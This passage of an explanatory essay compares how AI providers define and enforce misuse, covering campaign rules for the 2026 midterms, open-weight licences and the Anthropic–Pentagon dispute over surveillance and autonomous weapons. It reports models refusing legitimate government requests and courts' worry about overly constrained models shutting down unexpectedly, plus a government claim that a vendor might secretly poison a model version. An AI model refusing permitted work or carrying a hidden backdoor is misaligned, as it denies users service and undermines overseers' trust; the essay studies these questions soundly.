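Similarly, if the state agency that searches its citizens' data uses Claude to track critics of the government through their past communications, it breaks Anthropic's policy even though it breaks no law. If it looks for people who are owed a pension, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review recommendations about eligibility for benefits, unless the agency simply grants the benefit. Treating grants differently makes sense because someone wrongly refused a pension suffers more than someone wrongly given one. This rule fits the harm sense better than the purpose standard did, since the agency's purpose alone no longer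 determines whether the use is acceptable.

Meta's rules reach people mainly through the licences for its downloadable Llama models. In 2024 Klyman found that these licences did not ban campaigning and barred sexual content only if it concerned prostitution or sexual violence. According to the newsletter Somantix Ledger, Meta has since copied six prohibitions from the EU's AI Act into its worldwide policy, including those on social scoring and predictive policing, so they now also apply to users outside the EU.

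The same is true of DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, but with a different government's values. Its 2024 terms barred users from subverting state power and from "damaging the honor and interests of the state". Klyman traces this wording to China's official list of 31 risks, so DeepSeek could hardly drop the rule on its own. The dissidents who write leaflets about police beatings would probably be breaking DeepSeek's terms, but probably not OpenAI's or Anthropic's if their accounts are truthful. OpenAI could still object if they sent out thousands of messages for a particular party.

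### Campaign adverts in the 2026 midterms

The rules on campaigning mattered most in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the company's ban on making or distributing campaign messages at scale, including images and video. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the same paragraph can be acceptable or prohibited depending on where it is used. A candidate may have ChatGPT help draft a speech that the candidate will deliver, but a campaign may not have it write emails to supporters, even if a person checks every email before it goes out.

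OpenAI justifies this rule by saying it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", not by saying that campaign emails are harmful. That is a reason for caution about a whole practice. OpenAI makes clear that the rule applies to volunteers as well as to official campaigns, so a volunteer who writes honest emails for a school-board candidate breaks it but may not have harmed anyone.

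The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ on campaign adverts that contain invented scenes. OpenAI's rule prohibits any advert that a campaign makes for mass distribution, whether its scenes are real, invented or clearly labelled. Anthropic's rule prohibits adverts that mislead people. A campaign can probably use Claude to script a shot of empty supermarket shelves if it labels the shot as a dramatisation, but not if it presents the shot as news footage. Google's rule also prohibits deception, but applies only if the user makes the misleading claim *in order to* deceive.

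The same labelled campaign advert can therefore count as misuse under OpenAI's policy and as ordinary use under the other two. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide what is misleading, but it stops honest campaigning. Anthropic's rule interferes less with campaigning but relies on a judgment about what is misleading, which people make differently depending on their politics. For example, one party's supporters may see an invented scene of a city on fire as a fair warning, while the other's may see it as a lie.

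OpenAI also avoids refusing some requests by turning images of election interference, or images that might discourage people from voting, into cartoons. A satirist can still make the point, and viewers are less likely to mistake the picture for a photograph. OpenAI adds that a cartoon can still break its rules. This is sensible, because a cartoon can also give the wrong polling day.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often people broke the company's election rules, based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the rules, which would be five conversations at most in a sample of that size. A figure based on so few cases is very uncertain. It also depends on the rule, and Anthropic might have found more violations in the same conversations if it had counted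 every campaign email, as OpenAI's policy would require. A small share of conversations can still do damage, because a single one can produce an advert that millions of people see.

### Conditions and exceptions

Most rules on contested uses are conditional. A flat ban on breaking into networks, for example, would also stop the consultants whom owners hire to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic therefore requires the owner's authorisation, and lets security researchers apply for looser safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. A similar programme covers the life sciences. OpenAI has offered its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to registered makers of voting machines.

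Verification lets a company distinguish users by who they are, which it can't do by filtering requests alone. It lowers the share of harmful users among those who get access, so even an evaluator as cautious as Boris might allow the use. But it disadvantages people who can't easily prove who they are, such as amateur security researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also accept some uses only with human review, because they worry about mistakes. OpenAI requires review for high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and credit, and Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer with the authority to change the recommendation. An employer who lets a chatbot reject applicants unsupervised breaks both policies, although the employer may only want to save time. This is closer to the 1997 meaning of misuse, relying on a machine too much, than to malicious use.

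Some policies let particular customers do things that are prohibited for others, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the rules are based on harm. OpenAI says that some "otherwise prohibited uses" benefit society and that it may allow them for specific partners after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate.

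This might be favouritism, or it might reflect real differences between customers, like those that let a hospital but not a passer-by keep morphine. One can tell which by asking whether the provider could give a reason that would apply to any customer in the same position. An agency's independent oversight would be such a reason, but how much it pays would not. Outsiders can rarely check, since the contracts are usually private. Klyman noted this problem in 2024, when it was unclear how far companies' private agreements with distributors changed their published rules.

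Google reserves the most discretion. It may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Applying that last exception effectively means weighing harm against benefit, which is the judgment that a list of rules was supposed to replace.

### Rules that the companies reversed

Providers have changed their policies on several contested uses. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. Its current policy bans spam but not these tools, and hardly anyone today would call building a tweet generator misuse.

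The change on military use was more serious. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. In its changelog, OpenAI describes that month's update only as clarifying the policies and adding guidance on particular services. The November 2026 policy still bans developing weapons but allows national security work that OpenAI has reviewed and approved. Anthropic kept its own limits on military use, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

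In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The pledge covered what Google itself would build and was never a rule for customers. Google's usage policy forbids helping with violence and illegal activities but has no separate entry for weapons.

Anthropic relaxed its rules on campaigning in two stages. It used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the company adopted that rule because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy, and that users had since complained that it also limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it prohibited only deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that the November 2026 policy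 then dropped the rule against personalised targeting based on people's profiles.

Suppose a campaign uses Claude to pick out voters who might care about a hospital closure and sends them a truthful leaflet about it. Anthropic's policy prohibited this on 11 November 2026 but apparently allowed it the next day, provided the campaign broke no other rule, such as the one on private data. OpenAI still prohibits it. Nothing about the voters changed overnight, so if targeting them was wrong on the 11th, it was still wrong on the 12th.

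In the rule sense, misuse is whatever a company currently dislikes, since the company can rewrite its rules. But these reversals don't prove that misuse is nothing more than that. Anthropic said that its old rule had stopped *legitimate* uses, which would have been impossible if a use were legitimate only when the company approved of it. The company was treating its rule as an attempt to get something right, as the normative view describes.

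This doesn't show that the new rules are better. Companies gain customers when they relax a restriction, so a change in their favour deserves more suspicion than one that costs them money. Some changes tighten restrictions instead. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company had already prohibited this, but it gathered the scattered rules into one section that covers both commercial and political deception. The section also names the newer practice of planting content on sites falsely presented as independent so that search engines and chatbots will repeat it.

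### Licences for models that people download

A provider can't take back a downloaded model the way it can close an account. Twelve of the 30 providers in Klyman's study released the weights of their main models, the numbers needed to run a model on one's own computer, but still restricted how people could use the models. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model for the listed purposes "or allow others to" do so. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers models that other people derive from Google's. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, anyone who passes on DeepSeek's model must include the same restrictions in the recipient's licence.

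It is doubtful how much of this a court would enforce. These are copyright licences, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. Even if it does, the developer may have no right to sue someone who received the model third-hand. Developers also have few ways of finding out what people do with a model on their own computers. This may be one reason the providers of downloadable models prohibited slightly more uses on average than the others, 24.5 against 20, since adding a rule makes little difference to them if nobody will enforce it. The restrictions probably still influence companies, whose lawyers don't like to take the risk.

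Such licences also conflict with the Open Source Definition, under which a licence may not discriminate against fields of endeavour. An open-source licence can't forbid the use of a program in business or genetic research, for example. By that definition, a model whose licence bars weapons work is not open source, even if anyone can download it.

People who support the principle can believe that fraud is wrong and that courts should punish it, while denying that a software developer should be the one to decide. They also make the practical argument that a programmer who combines 50 components, each with a different list of forbidden uses, has to obey all 50 lists. Opponents argue that the law is slow and varies from country to country, and that someone who releases a powerful tool has some responsibility for what it does. The two sides disagree about who should enforce a standard, so neither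 has to treat misuse as a matter of taste.

In 2024, the French provider Mistral had 38 prohibitions in its terms for customers who used its models online, but anyone could download its model Mixtral-8x7B under a licence with no restrictions on use. Sending the same spam could therefore break Mistral's rules if the spammer used its online service, but not if they ran the downloaded model.

### What the model cannot see

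Many of these rules depend on facts that don't appear in the request. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this limits what refusal training can achieve. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The email's text is ordinary, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which is not given to the model. A developer who wanted to stop a model from writing phishing emails would therefore have to stop it from writing ordinary emails too.

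The same problem arises with homework, and even with disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still help a propagandist, who could have it summarise real news stories accurately and add the misleading context by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. A developer can prevent such images only by blocking all nudes. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worth doing, because people can do without AI-generated nudes much more easily than without emails.

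Their argument has become somewhat weaker since 2024, because companies now sell agents that carry out whole tasks. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake bank login page and sends out the link has access to all the evidence. But a careful criminal can still divide the work between several accounts or models so that none of them receives enough information to reveal the fraud.

But the argument concerns refusals, and a usage policy is addressed to the user, who knows the context. The student knows the essay is homework, and the security consultant knows whether the network's owner agreed to the test. A rule against unauthorised testing therefore makes sense even if no model can detect a violation, just as a rule against lying on an insurance form makes sense even though the form can't detect lies. Klyman points out that most users are not bad actors and may follow a policy even where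 enforcement has gaps.

A policy also gives the provider grounds to act later, when it knows more. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone, and may be able to match them to an attack that has already happened. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution might also deter some people.

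Klyman argues that relying on the user shifts responsibility from the company that built the model to people who may be unable to bear it. Blaming someone who spreads instructions for self-harm is reasonable, but the same rule puts a suicidal person who asks a chatbot for a method in breach of contract. Enforcement also requires companies to monitor what their customers write, and it can discourage researchers who test models for weaknesses, since testing often involves making a model do what the policy prohibits. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major providers fully exempted such researchers.

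Companies that judge accounts by their patterns of behaviour will sometimes be wrong. Rijo notes that Anthropic used to say it might act if it *learned* of a violation, and now says it might act if it *suspects* one, though it has added warnings as a milder response. Acting on suspicion stops more fraudsters before they reach their victims, but it also catches more innocent customers. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes an appeal for people with restricted accounts. A novelist could use such an appeal to show that a scene didn't break the rule, but not to change the rule.

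## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over lawful uses

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) disagreed over two clauses in a usage policy. The clauses barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". The dispute resembles the case of the state agency that legally searches its citizens' data, except that here the supplier objected.

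### The contract and the demand

Much of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from a ruling in one of the resulting lawsuits, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but kept the two prohibitions. The prohibitions were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

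In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on an internal Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that their emails became public through the litigation at the end of June. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said his proposals came from knowing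 how the models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

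Amodei (2026) publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

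### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The first law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, and held that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but dropped this after Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many other software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before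 using it.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. Some of her evidence came from the government's own conduct, such as Michael's email and later talks about using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in sensitive work. She also blocked the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

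The second law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

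| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures at issue | One designation, the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
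| Outcome | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference between the rulings, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which attacked Anthropic's politics and supposed arrogance, so she had more reason to suspect retaliation.

The courts also drew different conclusions from the earlier incidents. Lin found that in 2025 a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are very weak evidence of a plan to sabotage anything, but somewhat better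 evidence that a commander might be unsure whether Claude would do a task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that this uncertainty worried the majority, and quotes the judges on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for the Pentagon. Other agencies may still use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for unrelated business.

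On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

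Both cases concerned whether the government could treat Anthropic as it did. Neither court had to decide whether the two disputed uses are legal, whether they are wrong, or whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude was not at issue in either case. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors, and the D.C. Circuit didn't order Anthropic to sell anything.

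### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon mainly argues that Anthropic, which nobody elected, shouldn't decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. In an interview that the military blogger CDR Salamander transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), Michael said that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the manufacturer doesn't tell the Pentagon where it can fly the plane.

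He also objected on practical grounds. He says that when he asked Anthropic what would happen if officers had two minutes to shoot down a hypersonic missile, the company told him to call, and that it later denied this. In a court declaration, he described a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to phone for permission for an exception. If that is accurate, the offer was useless for emergencies. CDR Salamander compares such limits to those that allied governments put on their troops in Afghanistan, where a district might have 2,500 soldiers but only 100 who could go on combat missions.

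Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that a vendor creates uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

This gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from another company. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors, and he offered to help it switch. But it is a poor reason to stop an aircraft-parts company from using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement would have done.

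The word "veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power. Anthropic later said that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that it had never sought a role in operational decisions. It could have complained about a breach of contract but couldn't have switched Claude off. The Pentagon has more reason to worry about refusals that Anthropic trains into a model, since users may not discover them until they need the model's help. Testing before deployment reduces that risk but probably can't cover every request.

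### Anthropic's argument

Amodei had different reasons for the two exceptions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems aren't reliable enough to control them and the necessary oversight doesn't exist. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. Michael's comparison with aircraft supports Anthropic here, because a manufacturer's warning about what its product can't safely do deserves attention. But the Pentagon also tests models and knows more about weapons, so Anthropic's judgment isn't decisive.

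The objection to surveillance would remain even if the technology improved, and would probably become more serious. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record showing that a phone was outside a clinic reveals little, but an AI system could combine it with thousands of others to work out the owner's illnesses, friends and politics, and do this for millions of people. No agency has enough analysts to do this by hand, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. Its legality is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered it and found it acceptable.

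But Congress should be the one to change an outdated law, and Anthropic has no special expertise in what a democracy should allow. The company can still decline to take part, as a printer can turn down a pamphlet without claiming the right to ban it.

*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) goes further and argues that the Constitution protects this refusal. Özden says that Anthropic would have had to create new models that would do the disputed work to satisfy the Pentagon, and that the Supreme Court's decision in *303 Creative* protects it from being forced to. This argument depends on what the existing models would refuse. If the limits existed only in the contract, as Lin found, the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to delete two clauses, which is harder to describe as forcing the company to create something.

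Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already illegal and that using autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law. A contract for "any lawful purpose" would then arguably exclude both, which raises the question of why Anthropic needed exceptions. One answer is that people disagree about what the law allows. Amodei thinks some mass surveillance is currently legal, and the Pentagon's lawyers might agree with him. A clause that names a prohibited use leaves less room for argument. It is also unclear why the Pentagon didn't accept the clauses, since it would have given up very little if both uses were illegal anyway.

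### What rival providers agreed to

Other companies were more accommodating. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that xAI quickly agreed to supply its model Grok without restrictions. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work the day after Anthropic's designation. It publicly claimed that the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

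The contract language OpenAI published was weaker than this. Its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Hegseth can rewrite department policy, so he could remove part of the limit himself. The limit on surveillance covers only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information". That might permit monitoring with a few constraints, or monitoring based on records that anyone can buy. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

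These deals weaken the practical case for Anthropic's refusal, since the Pentagon could apparently get much of what it wanted elsewhere, but they don't show that the refusal was mistaken. A doctor who refuses to write a false sick note isn't wrong to refuse just because another doctor will write it.

### "All lawful uses" as a standard

Using the law as the only limit has strong advantages. Soldiers need to learn only one set of rules instead of a different set for each supplier. The laws are mostly public, voters can remove the people who make them, and courts can correct officials who break them.

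This works less well for secret surveillance. An agency's own lawyers usually decide first whether a search is legal, and its targets may never learn enough to sue. The customer may also write some of the rules, as with the department policy in OpenAI's contract. And "lawful" includes everything that lawmakers haven't yet prohibited.

If legality were the general test of misuse, police in China who track dissidents with AI would not be misusing it, provided Chinese law allows the tracking. An American official could reasonably reply that only laws made by an elected government deserve this deference. But legality would then be only part of the test, and elected governments have also passed unjust laws.

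### Which sense of misuse each side relied on

The Pentagon treated misuse as breaking a rule, and held that the law was the only rule that should count. Under the terms in force, mass surveillance of Americans with Claude would have been misuse by that definition, because Anthropic's policy forbade it. But the two sides were arguing about whether to replace that policy, and they couldn't settle this by appealing to the policy itself. If Anthropic had signed, the same surveillance would have been authorised by the provider and, on the Pentagon's view, legal, so anyone who still called it misuse would have needed a reason other than a broken rule.

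Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is closest to the purpose sense of misuse. In the court record, Anthropic describes its policy as excluding "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The objection is also close to the 1997 meaning, since the danger is that commanders will rely too much on a machine.

The surveillance objection doesn't quite fit the harm sense of misuse, because Amodei's public refusal didn't accuse the Pentagon of wanting to hurt Americans. One of his worries was that Claude would collect more than its users intended. In an essay that January he had also warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which would involve people who mean harm. So his position seems to be that a supplier should refuse some uses even when the present customer means well, because the harm could be very great and a later official may have worse intentions. This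 is a reason to prohibit a use without accusing the Pentagon of misuse.

The D.C. Circuit used the word "misuse" without defining it. Judge Katsas described how Claude could identify a target and launch a strike by itself, then wrote that the technology's power is obvious, "as is its potential for misuse". He may have meant only that powerful tools are dangerous in the wrong hands. But if he meant the strike as an example of misuse, he was applying a standard other than law or permission, because a legally authorised commander could order it.

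Hegseth came close to the disfavour view when he dismissed Anthropic's limits as "ideological whims". But Anthropic based its reasons on things other people can check, such as what records the government can buy and how often AI systems make mistakes. The disfavour view better fits Lin's account of why the government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. She found that officials did so largely because they resented the company's criticism. Because the law defines the term, she could also find that they had applied it wrongly.

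## How to define harmful use when standpoints differ

Parties to disputes about misuse often defend a standard that suits them, as Anthropic and the Pentagon each did. Several writers have looked for a standard that doesn't depend on the evaluator's preferences. The main candidates are human rights, the law, principles that people with different moral outlooks can all accept, and rules that the public helps to write.

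### Human rights

Ball and Hackemann propose a test of misuse in *Position*, their paper on how censors can use alignment methods, the techniques that make a model behave as its developer wants. They need a test because training that stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They count a use of these techniques as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. They also count it as misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can neither see nor challenge the decisions.

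They take the rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, to which nearly every state is formally committed, so critics can hold a government to a standard it has accepted. The second condition can also cover companies. Elon Musk, for example, announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed. Read literally, though, the condition would not cover a company that manipulated only ten million people.

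Ball and Hackemann say that these cases are misuse under even the strictest definition, but admit that others are less clear. Societies disagree, for instance, about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. In such cases, they write, any assessment, including a scientist's, "will always be influenced by one's own sociocultural background". Admitting this doesn't commit them to the view that misuse is use that evaluators disfavour.

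The main objection is that people disagree about how to interpret rights. The Universal Declaration prohibits only "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and it allows laws to limit rights for reasons such as public order. A ministry that bans leaflets about police beatings will say it is protecting public order. A court can reject this, but only by deciding what a democratic society needs. Rights can also conflict. A campaign that makes adverts with invented scenes can appeal to freedom of expression, while misled voters can appeal to their right to genuine elections.

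The test also doesn't fit ordinary crime very well, because human rights law mainly binds states, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot is not one of a powerful few. Ball and Hackemann wrote the test for alignment methods, so this isn't a fault in their paper, but a general definition of harmful use would need more than this test.

### The law as it stands

Positive law is the law that some authority has made, whether or not it is just. Much of it applies to AI without mentioning it. For example, laws against fraud still apply when a chatbot writes the messages. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the common law, which judges build up case by case, can already govern new technologies, and that laws passed in fear of them tend to be "bespoke but brittle". Ramakrishnan's article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for holding developers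 of foundation models liable in the United States. Negligence depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, so courts can apply it to products that no lawmaker foresaw, though they still have to decide what was reasonable.

The main problem with using the law as the standard is that the law can require the conduct that critics call misuse. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly makes providers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A provider that trains its chatbot to refuse them obeys the law. It may also apply the strictest country's rules to all its users, because training a separate model for each market is expensive.

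Ball and Hackemann think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but might protect a company that manipulates its own model's answers. If so, a legal definition of misuse would cover only the government's manipulation, even if both misled users in the same way.

### Principles that different outlooks can share

The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a free society would always disagree about religion and morality. He looked for political principles that they could all accept for their own reasons, and called such agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic may condemn phishing because it is theft, a utilitarian because it does more harm than good, and a libertarian because it takes property without real consent. All three can support a rule against phishing without settling which of them is right about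 morality.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that evidence and reason are unlikely to persuade everyone of a single moral theory, so people need to agree on principles to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest. Since AI may come to affect people everywhere, they suggest aiming for a "global overlapping consensus" reached through inclusive discussion, partly because the people affected have a right to be heard. They also agree with John Stuart Mill that each person has access to only part of the truth.

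Gabriel and Ghazavi report that AI ethics guidelines tend to converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, though they share the concern that the people consulted don't represent everyone affected. But principles that nearly everyone accepts tend to be too general to settle contested cases. For example, the information ministry and the exiled lawyer could both sign a principle against harm and still disagree about the leaflets.

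Widely shared views can also be wrong. In the "Moral Machine" experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, and those in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that such views are hard to justify however many people hold them. Rawls's answer was to seek agreement only among reasonable outlooks, but somebody still has to decide which outlooks are reasonable, as with the constructivists' test.

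### Rules that the public helps to write

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by researchers at Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to let the public write a model's rules. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

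Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a version of the online platform Polis. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

The researchers didn't simply choose the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. For each statement *s*, the researchers estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree, and multiplied the two probabilities:

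score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Suppose group A contains three-quarters of the participants. If 90% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in A and 60% of B support another, it also has 90% support overall but scores only 0.60. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution for its models. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first statement would get in.

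They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution, so although their results show that public rules can produce a good model, they are weaker evidence that it behaves as the public wanted.

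*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours written principles because the public can understand and debate them, which is much harder with the judgments of paid raters. But the organisers of such an exercise make many of the decisions. Huang and colleagues chose the population, the first statements and the cut-off. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", which bears directly on misuse, because changing the constitution couldn't give the model a way to report anything.

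Public proposals can also conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists contradictory suggestions from the same exercise, such as the proposals that AI should "always be intensely honest" and that it should always take people's feelings into account. People who vote on one statement at a time don't have to choose which should take priority when two conflict.

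For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a language model that ranked the answers by the company's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. That model had already learned from human preference data, which may have raised the figure. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the public agreed least with the rules on the most contested uses.

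OpenAI decided which of the resulting changes to adopt, and didn't ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they meant. It had some reason not to adopt every change, because participants judged individual answers, and someone who likes a persuasive political message may not have considered what happens if a campaign generates a million of them. Still, OpenAI consulted the public without giving it control over the final decision.

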